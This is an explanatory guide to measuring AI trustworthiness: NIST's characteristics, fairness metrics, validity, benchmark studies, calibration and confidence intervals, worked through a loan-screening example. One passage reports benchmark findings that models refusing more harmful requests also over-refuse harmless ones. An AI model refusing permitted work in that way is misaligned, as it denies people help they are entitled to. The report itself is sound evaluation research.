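# Measuring AI Trustworthiness: Choosing Metrics for Each Property and Knowing When Human Judgement Is Needed

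## What trustworthiness properties are and what it means to measure one

An AI system is trustworthy when people have good grounds to rely on it. That idea is too broad to test directly, so standards bodies and researchers break it into trustworthiness properties, which are qualities a system should have to deserve reliance, such as accuracy, fairness, robustness, privacy, explainability and safety. For each property they look for a metric, which is a rule for turning observations of the system into a number. The share of correct answers on a test is a metric, and so is the gap between a program's loan approval rates for men and women.

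The observations come from a measurement method, which is a procedure for producing evidence. The method may be a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), a deliberate attack on the system, a study of people using the system, or a field trial. One method can yield several metrics or none. For example, interviewing a nurse about how a diagnostic tool fails on night shifts produces no number, but it may produce the most useful evidence anyone will get.

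Trustworthiness properties are attributes of an AI system. Some writers instead use "trustworthiness" for people's belief that a system deserves to be relied on. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this perception from the attribute itself. The two can differ, and the paper cites work in which ChatGPT's legal information often led laypeople to trust it too much. A survey of user trust measures opinion, so a poor system can still score high.

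### The properties in NIST's framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, is a common starting point for listing the properties. NIST released it on January 26, 2023, as voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its chapter on the properties, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven "characteristics", with several definitions taken from international standards. The table pairs each characteristic with a question that a bank might ask about a program that screens loan applications.

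| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | A question about a loan-screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use and goes on doing so under the expected conditions. Accuracy and robustness belong here. | How often does it correctly predict who will repay, and does that hold in a recession? |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. | Can a wrong approval cost a borrower their home? |
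| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and unexpected events, and recovers or degrades gracefully. | Can an applicant win approval by tampering with the form? |
| Accountable and transparent | Information about the system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it, and someone answers for the outcomes. | To whom does a rejected applicant complain? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached an output, and what the output means for its purpose. | Can a loan officer tell why the program rejected someone? |
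| Privacy-enhanced | The system protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about them. | Can an outsider work out whose records trained the program? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination. | Do equally creditworthy people in two groups have the same chance? |

NIST treats the property in the first row as the base for the rest, because a system that fails at its job is not trustworthy even if it is private and well explained. Accountability and transparency matter for every other property, because outsiders struggle to establish whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair.

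Some of the rows overlap. NIST puts robustness, the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, under "valid and reliable". But it puts adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a system err, under security. Researchers tend to use "robustness" for resistance to these attacks as well, so a reader who looks up a metric by NIST's headings may find it under a different one.

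The seven properties should not be averaged into a total score because, in NIST's view, trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. A highly secure system that discriminates is still a bad system. Improving one property can also weaken another. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can in turn affect fairness. Measurement can show the size of such a trade-off, but how much accuracy to give up for privacy depends on the values at stake in the particular setting, which a test cannot determine.

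*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) divides trustworthiness differently from NIST, into six requirements based on 183 publications. One of them, human agency and oversight, has no separate entry in NIST's list. NIST lists safety separately, but Kowald, Scher and colleagues treat it as a general commitment underlying all six requirements. Mehrotra and colleagues, after reviewing 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, call trustworthiness a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it.

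NIST's own list may soon change. According to a note at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The revision is under way, but no new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. NIST did publish a concept note in April for a companion profile on critical infrastructure. The entry on fairness looks most likely to change, because version 1.0 explains fairness partly in terms of equity. The revised framework may also have a new name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that a September executive order directed agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "AI", and NIST (2026) already uses "SI" in a November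 draft on attacks against machine-learning systems.

### From a word to a decision

Four steps lie between a word such as "fair" and a decision about whether to use a system. For a bank that wants its screening program to be fair to two groups of applicants, they might run as follows:

1. A concept: the program should treat the two groups fairly.
2. A precise definition: the program is fair if it approves the same share of applicants in each group. Researchers call this demographic parity.
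3. A metric: the approval rate in one group minus the approval rate in the other.
4. A threshold: the bank will use the program only if the difference is smaller than five percentage points.

People can disagree at each step, and precision at a later step does not resolve a disagreement at an earlier one. They may disagree about the concept itself. The bank may judge fairness by the program's decisions, while a disability organisation may object that the unfairness comes before any decision, because blind applicants cannot complete the online form. NIST similarly notes that a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across groups can still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. It adds that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and may change with the application.

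Someone who accepts the bank's concept may still reject its definition. The bank's credit analyst might object that equal approval rates don't take into account who would repay, and define a fair program as one that approves the same share of *creditworthy* applicants in each group. Both definitions have serious defenders, and a program can satisfy one while failing the other.

People who agree on the definition of a property can still choose different metrics for it. If a bank approves loans for 10% of applicants in one group and 5% in another, the gap is five percentage points, the same as if the rates were 90% and 85%. But in the first case, applicants in the second group are half as likely to get a loan as those in the first group, and in the second case they are about 94% as likely. A bank that subtracts the rates will therefore treat the two cases as equal, while a bank that divides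 them will find a larger disparity in the first case.

Whether to set the threshold at five points rather than two or ten depends on the harm a wrong decision would do and who would bear it, not on arithmetic. NIST therefore advises organisations to use human judgment in choosing both the metrics and "the precise threshold values". In *Measure*, the framework's companion playbook, NIST suggests defining acceptable limits and what to do when a system exceeds them. It also asks organisations to record the metrics they considered but did not use, and to explain in writing why they left any property unmeasured. The written explanation matters because a property without a number is easily left out of a report.

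A reader who finds "fairness: 0.97" in a report cannot tell which definition of fairness was used or whether 0.97 is good. Evaluators can easily create this problem by starting at the third step, with whatever a software library computes, and reporting the result under the property's name from the first step.

### Validity and reliability

A metric can measure the wrong thing even when everyone has agreed on it. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is supposed to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result, and a measurement can be reliable without being valid.

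Suppose the bank wants to know whether rejected applicants understand the letters that explain its decisions. It runs each letter through a program that scores readability from the length of the words and sentences. The score is perfectly reliable, because the program gives the same letter the same score every time. But a letter that reads, in full, "Your score was too low. We used rule nine. The rule is final." would score very well, and the applicant would have no idea what went wrong or what to change. Validity depends on what someone claims the score shows, so this score has little validity as a measure of understanding, though it may be quite good as a measure of how easy the sentences are to read.

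The bank could measure understanding more directly by asking applicants to explain the decision in their own words and having staff grade the answers. This measure would probably be less reliable, since two graders will not always agree. Even specialists disagree, as happened when three researchers independently classified a quarter of the papers for Mehrotra and colleagues' review. Their average agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

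A measurement can also be valid only in the setting where the tester made it. For example, results from last year's applicants in one city may not carry over to this year's applicants in another. NIST calls the degree to which results carry over to other settings "external validity" and recommends assessing it for all measurements.

"Valid and reliable" also comes first on NIST's list of characteristics, where the words describe the system rather than the measurement. In that sense, a loan program is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Either the program or its test can be reliable when the other is not.

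### True and false positives and negatives

Many metrics of accuracy and fairness start from the same four counts. They apply whenever a system gives a yes-or-no answer and the tester knows the right one. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the system's answer, "true" and "false" to whether the answer was right. If approval is the positive answer, the loan program can produce:

- a true positive, when it approves an applicant who would repay;
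- a false positive, when it approves an applicant who would not repay;
- a true negative, when it rejects an applicant who would not repay;
- a false negative, when it rejects an applicant who would have repaid.

"Positive" refers to the answer a program is built to detect, whether that answer is good or bad. If the bank had built the program to detect future defaulters, rejection would be the positive answer. True positives would then become true negatives, false positives would become false negatives, and vice versa. Readers therefore need to know which answer counted as positive to interpret a false positive rate.

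The two errors also hurt different people. A false positive costs the bank money and may leave a borrower with a debt they cannot pay, while a false negative denies a creditworthy person a loan.

Suppose the program is tested on 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 600 would repay a loan and 400 would not. In group B, 400 would repay and 600 would not. In both groups, the program approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Group A therefore has 480 true positives (80% of 600) and 80 false positives (20% of 400). The other counts follow in the same way.

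| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Would repay, rejected (false negatives) | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Would not repay, rejected (true negatives) | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| All approved | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |
| All rejected | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

The program makes 200 errors in each group. Most of the errors in group A are rejections of people who would have repaid, while most in group B are approvals of people who would not have. The program gives creditworthy applicants the same chance of approval in both groups, but it approves 560 people in one group and 440 in the other. Whether this is unfair depends on which definition of fairness is used, and the counts can't determine which one to use.

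In the invented test, we know who would repay because we made up the data, but a real bank observes repayment only on the loans it grants. It could not tell which of the 1,000 people the program rejects are the 200 false negatives, who would have repaid, and which are the 800 true negatives, who would not. It would have to estimate the split, or lend to a sample of those rejected and wait to see who repays.

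Loan screening is also a fairly old-fashioned use of AI, in which a model sorts cases and a person or a rule acts on the result. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) calls governance approaches designed for such predictive systems "brittle" for agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The four counts can still be used for an agent, but someone must first decide what a single case is and which behaviour counts as positive.

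### What a program can complete and what needs a person

Once the table exists, a program can do the rest of the arithmetic, and any two programs that apply the same formula to it will get the same result. More generally, a program can complete a measurement once people have fixed the inputs, the correct answers and the scoring rule.

Kowald and colleagues argue that technical requirements such as robustness can rely on established metrics and tests, while human-centred ones often call for ethical, legal and cultural considerations. That seems right as a rough guide, but each property involves both metrics and human judgement. Measuring fairness involves a lot of arithmetic once someone has picked a definition. Measuring robustness requires a person to decide which changes to an input a real attacker could make, and which of them should leave the right answer unchanged.

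Human evaluation is any measurement in which people rate outputs, use the system while being observed, or decide what a result means. The bank needs it to learn whether applicants understand their letters, because that has to be tested with the applicants themselves. The bank would also need it for a chatbot that advises on debt, since somebody has to judge which advice is harmful. An automated grader, a program (often a language model) that scores another system's outputs, can produce thousands of such judgements, but somebody must check them against the judgements of competent people.

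A program may be able to check very little about accountability. It can confirm that the bank's documents name a person responsible for the screening system, but someone has to file a complaint to find out whether that person answers it and has the authority to reverse a rejection.

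## Choosing a metric and checking that it measures the property

An organisation should start choosing a metric by identifying the harm it wants to avoid, and end with a written record that an outsider can check. NIST suggests many actions for this in its *Measure* playbook. The steps below are the main ones, in a workable order for the bank's loan-screening program.

1. Name the harm and who bears it. NIST advises organisations to start with the most significant risks, so someone has to rank them. The bank's accounts show what a bad loan costs, but not what a rejection costs a creditworthy applicant. In the test of 2,000 applicants, the program rejected 200 such people. If the credit team draws up the list of harms alone, it may leave them out, which is one reason NIST recommends consulting affected communities and experts from outside the development team.

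2. Define the property for this use. The bank might decide that the program is fair if creditworthy applicants in both groups have the same chance of approval. It must then define "creditworthy", which nobody can observe on the day someone applies. Repaying in full within five years is one stand-in, and never missing three payments in a row is another, and some borrowers would pass one and fail the other. NIST warns that developers often construct such proxies for things they cannot observe, like honesty or "hireability", and asks them to document the assumptions behind each one.

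3. List candidate metrics. For the bank these could include the gap in approval rates between the groups, the same gap among creditworthy applicants only, and the number of successful appeals in each group. Methods that produce no number, such as interviews with rejected applicants, belong on the list too.

4. Ask what each candidate leaves out. The gap in approval rates is 12 percentage points (56% against 44%), but it takes no account of who would repay. The gap among creditworthy applicants is zero, but it takes the repayment records at face value, even if group B repaid less often because lenders charged it higher interest. Neither covers people who gave up on the application form. A useful exercise is to imagine a system that does the harm from step 1 and still scores well.

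5. Set the threshold before testing. With a limit of five points, the program fails on the first gap and passes on the second. A team that has already seen both results can pick the one it passes, and will probably think of good reasons for doing so. NIST also recommends a separate testing team, and a check on whether the testers have any incentive to find problems.

6. Record the rejected metrics and the properties left unmeasured. The bank's record might include the sentence "We did not measure whether blind applicants can complete the form, because we keep no data on abandoned applications." Having written that down, somebody may decide to start keeping the data. Where no good measurement exists yet, NIST suggests following the risk by other means, such as rewards for outsiders who report flaws, research with users, and a way for people to contest faulty outputs.

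The bank will have to repeat some of these checks after launch, because a metric that worked for applicants during an economic boom may not detect problems that arise in a recession. NIST recommends comparing a system's performance before and after deployment and documenting how the test conditions differed from the real ones.

### The usual metrics and their blind spots

For step 3, most people start with the metrics already used in their field. The table lists a common metric for each property, when its number is informative, and the most important thing it misses.

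| Property | Usual metric | What the metric assumes | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers on a test set | The recorded answers are right, and the test cases resemble those in real use | Some errors do far more harm than others |
| Fairness | Gap between groups in approval rates (demographic parity) or in error rates | The records show each person's group correctly, and the decision counted is the one that matters | People who never reach the decision, and unfairness within a group |
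| Robustness | Adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack | Real attackers make only changes within the tester's limit, and have no better attack | Changes outside the limit, such as an invented employer |
| Privacy | Privacy epsilon, which limits how much one person's data can affect the output | The developers implemented the method correctly and defined "one person's data" sensibly | Leaks by other routes, such as an employee who copies the files |
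| Explainability | Fidelity, how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour | The tester's changes to the inputs are realistic | Whether anyone understands the explanation |
| Safety of a language model | Attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour | The grader recognises that behaviour, and the attacks resemble real ones | Harm in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking |
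| Security and resilience | Time to detect an incident and restore service | The organisation notices its incidents | Intrusions that nobody detects |
| Accountability and transparency | No settled metric; one option is the share of appeals that receive a reasoned answer | People know they can appeal | Those who never appeal |

A metric's score can stay the same even when an assumption behind it fails. If applicants learn that the program favours a certain job title and start to claim it, the adversarial accuracy from last year's test won't reflect this, because the tester only altered incomes by a few percent. The bank therefore needs somebody who knows how people cheat on loan applications, as well as somebody who can run the attack software.

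### NIST's catalogue of metrics

NIST maintains a much longer list, the public catalogue in its Metrology Center, with 82 metrics and 64 measurement methods. Each entry gives a one- or two-sentence definition, the trustworthiness characteristics and development stages it applies to, and references to the research behind it. Many also list software. The methods range from well-known benchmarks to focus groups and limited trials in real workplaces.

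NIST states that inclusion in the catalogue "does not constitute NIST endorsement, validation, or determination of suitability". Anyone with a free GitHub account can propose an entry in about half an hour using the online guide, and reviewers discuss it in public. The catalogue is a good place to find candidates and their original papers, but readers still have to do steps 4 and 5 themselves.

A metric's category or name can be misleading. The eight metrics that NIST lists under accountability and transparency all measure how much annotators agree when they label the same items. They are useful for checking human raters, but a bank could get perfect scores on all eight and still give rejected applicants no one to complain to. "Attack success rate" appears twice with different meanings, so a report that gives only the name and a figure of 4% is ambiguous. In the privacy entry, it is the fraction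 of test cases in which an attacker correctly infers someone's identity or sensitive attributes, and in the security entry, it is the percentage of adversarial inputs that the system misclassifies.

The entry for demographic parity also includes a common threshold of 0.8, the "four-fifths rule". The loan program's approval rate for group B is 0.79 times the rate for group A, so it narrowly fails. It would pass with eight more approvals in group B. The rule comes from US guidance on hiring, and a bank that adopts it for lending should have its own reason for doing so, since eight more approvals are unlikely to make an unfair program fair.

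### What the EU AI Act requires providers to declare

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess people's credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of these systems will have to declare their levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

The duty on robustness is looser. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness, but its requirement to declare metrics covers only accuracy. Under Article 13, providers must also state in the instructions for use the level of robustness against which they tested the system, again with metrics required only for accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

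Article 15 does not list acceptable metrics or set a minimum score. The provider of the loan program could declare an accuracy of 80%, because the program gets 1,600 of 2,000 cases right, without telling the bank who suffers from the 400 errors. Article 9 of the Act is closer to step 5 above, because it requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. Whether those thresholds are good is still a matter of judgement. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds for the intended use among the points that need a contextual assessment and have no yes-or-no answer.

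These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected, so the loan program's provider has about another year. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Part of the reason is that technical standards were late. In the preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lawmakers wrote that this delay had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

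### Testing validity by comparing measures

A metric can appear in NIST's catalogue and in a provider's legal declaration and still not measure the property it is named after. Psychologists have long had the same problem, because they also measure things that nobody can see, such as personality. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking a measure by comparing it with others. Measures of the same concept should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity).

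Suppose the bank asks 200 rejected applicants to explain their letters in their own words and gives them a multiple-choice quiz about the decision. If the two measures rank the applicants similarly, that is evidence of convergent validity. The bank then gives them a vocabulary test. If the quiz scores follow vocabulary more closely than they follow the spoken explanations, the quiz has poor discriminant validity and mostly measures vocabulary.

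Measures can also agree because they share a method. Some people are good at multiple-choice tests whatever the subject, so two multiple-choice quizzes may produce similar rankings even if one is about loans and the other about geography. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring each concept by several methods and using each method on several concepts. If the measures are valid, they should agree mainly when they measure the same concept.

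Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this approach to language models. They collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety concepts such as bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and ranked the models on each one. They compared every pair of rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The main analysis covers 48 benchmarks, because the researchers dropped four on which the best models barely beat the median model and four on which a model's rank seemed to depend on how it formatted its answers.

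Capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Many correlations among bias benchmarks, among refusal benchmarks and among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content were close to zero or negative. A company could therefore choose the less biased of two models on one benchmark and find the order reversed on another.

The individual answers showed a similar pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted which items each model would get right on a pair of benchmarks, first assuming that a single underlying trait explained its results on both, then assuming a separate trait for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the predictions rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate traits raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for two benchmarks of the same capability and 0.032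 for two benchmarks of the same safety concept. Both gains are small, but the larger gain for safety suggests that benchmarks of the same safety concept have less in common than benchmarks of the same capability.

The capability benchmarks did badly on discriminant validity. Rankings on different reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks. Refusal and over-refusal (the tendency to turn down harmless requests) were clearly distinct. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a good score on one measure usually went with a bad score on the other. A buyer who looked only at refusal would miss the over-refusal.

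Desai and colleagues also tested whether the method of scoring mattered more than the concept being measured. The reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks they used come in three formats: multiple choice, free text that must match a stored answer, and free text graded by a language model. Sharing a format raised the predicted correlation between two benchmarks by 0.275, while sharing a concept raised it by 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between grading by a language model and everything else, the effect of format grew to 0.526 and the positive effect of concept disappeared. Automated graders make errors, and if two benchmarks use similar graders, shared errors may explain some of their agreement, so good results on both are weaker evidence than they appear.

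### When a bias score measures something else

BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, gives both an accuracy score and a bias score, and developers more often report accuracy. This is a problem because Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score correlates more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. The difference in average strength was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

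This may be because a model can get the questions wrong by being bad at reading as well as by relying on a stereotype. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model may pick John for either reason. As models get better at reasoning, their BBQ accuracy can therefore rise even if they are no less biased elsewhere. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

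The fairness test in DecodingTrust, another benchmark, had a similar problem. It asks a model to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, race, gender and education, then uses demographic parity to compare the guesses across groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may show a larger gap between groups and get a worse score. The test's results did correlate more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, by 0.14. NIST's catalogue lists this test under "Fair", so the catalogue's notice about endorsement matters in practice.

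Safety benchmarks can agree only weakly with each other even when they are well made. Desai and colleagues caution that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, and compare them to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs that need not rise and fall together. Bias may be similar. A model could avoid insulting stereotypes in conversation and still rank job applicants unfairly, in which case one benchmark should give it a good score and another a bad one. It would be a mistake to report either result as "bias" without saying which kind, and a narrower definition at step 2 would fix this.

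Reasoning and knowledge may also appear to overlap because some models are better than others at almost everything. The study did not control for this general ability when comparing the rankings, so two benchmarks could rank the models alike even if they measure different skills. The BBQ finding is more convincing than the overall pattern because the questions show how poor reasoning could produce the wrong answer.

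### Checking how a benchmark was built

Someone choosing a single benchmark may not have results from dozens of models. Reading the paper that introduced the benchmark takes less work and is often enough to reveal a problem. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

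About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. These percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers assessing the same paper was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be better or worse.

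Bean and colleagues used their findings to make eight recommendations for benchmark builders, and people choosing a benchmark can use them as questions. Does the paper define the concept and say what it excludes? Could a model fail for an unrelated reason? About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model could lose marks on a reasoning test for a misplaced bracket. Were the items sampled to represent the whole task, or taken from whatever data was at hand, as all items were in 12% of the benchmarks? The remaining recommendations cover reusing older datasets, checking whether test questions may have leaked into training data, making statistical comparisons, analysing errors, and explaining why the score supports the conclusion.

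A benchmark score can be better evidence for a narrow claim than for a broad one. Bean and colleagues applied the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems that is also in NIST's catalogue. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but were more doubtful that the scores are evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that some models' training data included the original questions or close copies.

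### Goodhart's law

A metric can also lose its validity after people adopt it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They find ways to improve the number without improving what it used to indicate.

Suppose the bank orders its developers to close the 12-point gap in approval rates. The quickest way is to pick 120 people at random from the 560 rejected applicants in group B and approve them. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 56%, which meets the bank's fairness target. But only 80 of those 560 people would repay a loan, so about 103 of the 120 new borrowers would have a loan they cannot afford to repay.

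A score can improve without the property improving, even when nobody is trying to game it. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers work to improve on a popular benchmark, they keep the techniques that raise its score, so their methods gradually come to fit that particular test. A training method can also pass some privacy audits without protecting people's data.

One defence is to test on material that developers haven't seen. NIST evaluates face recognition on images that developers cannot see, and LiveBench, a general language-model benchmark, regularly replaces its questions. Another defence is to track a second metric that nobody has been told to improve. The bank could track the share of approved applicants in group B who fail to repay, which would rise from 27% to about 40% under the quick fix.

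## Measuring accuracy, confidence and statistical uncertainty

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are four standard metrics that testers calculate from the counts of true and false positives and negatives (TP, FP, TN and FN). The share of approved applicants who fail to repay is one minus precision.

| Metric | Formula | Loan program | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how many of all the answers are right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 1,600 / 2,000 = 80% | Which kind of error the system makes |
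| Precision: how many of the "yes" answers are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | False negatives, here the good applicants it rejects |
| Recall: how many of the real positives the system finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | False positives, here the bad loans |
| F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 80% | Which of the two is low, and all true negatives |

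The four figures match only because half the invented applicants would repay and the program makes 200 errors of each kind. They usually differ, and a program can easily do well on just one. Approving everybody gives a recall of 100%, and approving only the safest applicant will probably give a precision of 100%.

F1 guards against both tricks because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. But Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* that F1 can hide which figure is low. A precision of 90% with a recall of 50% gives an F1 of 64%, and so does the reverse, but the bank turns away half its good customers in the first case and has half its loans go bad in the second.

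### Rare conditions and the cost of errors

Accuracy is most misleading when one answer is far more common than the other. Suppose a clinic tests a diagnostic system on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. A system that always answers "no" is right about the 9,900 healthy people, so its accuracy is 99%, but it finds none of the sick people and its recall is zero. A system that finds 90 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones has an accuracy of about 95%. A clinic that chose by accuracy alone would pick the system that never detects the disease.

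The better system flags 585 people, but only 90 of them are sick, so its precision is 15%. That may be fine if the other 495 just need a second blood test, but not if they go straight to surgery.

The choice of metric should therefore depend on the relative harm of the two errors. If a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, the clinic can look for the highest recall at a precision it can accept. If both errors matter, it can weight each error by its harm and add up the results.

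Suppose the bank does the same by making its loan program stricter, so that it approves 60% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not. Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, with 400 wrong rejections and 100 bad loans. If a bad loan costs the bank $4,000 and a wrong rejection costs it $500 in lost interest, the stricter version is still cheaper, at $600,000 against $900,000. But if the bank also counts $3,500 of harm to each person it wrongly rejects, both kinds of error cost $4,000 and the original version is cheaper by $400,000. The stricter version is better only if a bad loan costs more than twice as much as a wrong rejection. Somebody has to judge whether it does, because the test data contain no information about these costs.

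### Calibration

Many systems give a probability with each answer. A system is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time.

Calibration matters because people act on the predicted probabilities. If a default loses the bank $4,000 and a repaid loan earns it $500, the bank should approve an applicant only if the chance of repayment is above 4,000 / 4,500, or about 89%. If applicants whom the program rates at 90% actually repay 80% of the time, the bank will lose an average of $400 on each of them even though it follows its rule.

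The usual metric is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the N predictions into bins of similar confidence, and for each bin k compares the average confidence cₖ with the share aₖ that turned out right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions nₖ in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between each predicted probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

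Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose the program gives ten applicants a 90% chance of repaying, and eight repay. It gives ten others a 30% chance, and three repay. The gap between the predicted and actual repayment rates is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.05. The squared differences between each applicant's predicted chance and the outcome (1 if they repaid, 0 if not) add up to 3.8. Dividing by the 20 applicants gives a Brier score of 0.19.

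Suppose a program gives all twenty applicants a 55% chance of repaying, and eleven of them repay. Its ECE is zero, even though it doesn't separate safe borrowers from risky ones. Its Brier score is worse, at about 0.25, because the Brier score also rewards that separation. Another weakness of the ECE is that it depends on how the tester draws the bins, since overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out.

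Twenty applicants are also far too few to show whether the program is overconfident. If the first ten each had a 90% chance of repaying, eight or fewer would still repay about a quarter of the time, so the gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

### Confidence intervals

Chance affects accuracy in the same way. The loan program would have scored slightly differently on another 2,000 applicants. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing every score with its standard error. If a share p of the answers to n independent cases is right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For the loan program, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or 0.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 78.2% to 81.8%. If the bank repeated the test many times with new applicants and calculated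 an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the program's true accuracy.

This formula works badly for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. In some of Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 cases and a high true score, the 95% interval contained the true value 60% of the time or less. The Agresti–Coull interval is an easy fix. The tester adds two right answers and two wrong ones to the data before using the formula. F1 is not a simple proportion, so it needs a different method, the bootstrap. The tester draws thousands of random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much F1 varies among them.

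Often only some of the cases in a test set count towards a metric. Recall, for example, depends only on the real positives. According to Anglin, measuring a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes 145 positive cases with the Agresti–Coull method. For a disease that affects 1 person in 100, a clinic would have to test about 14,500 people to find that many.

A comparison of two systems needs an interval for the difference between their scores. Suppose a rival program scores 82% on the bank's 2,000 applicants, two points more than the original. If the bank treats the results as two separate tests, the interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the programs may be equally good. Miller advises comparing the systems case by case instead, because different systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If only the rival is right about 120 applicants, only the original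 is right about 80, and both are right or both wrong about each of the rest, the interval narrows to between 0.6 and 3.4 points, and the rival is probably better.

### Related test items

The formula assumes that each test item is independent of the others, and many tests break this assumption. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 points to 1.34.

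For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of items in a group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the bank's 2,000 applicants came from 100 employers, with 20 from each, one factory closure could turn 20 sound predictions into errors. With a ρ of only 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large and the interval 1.7 times as wide, so it runs from 77% to 83%.

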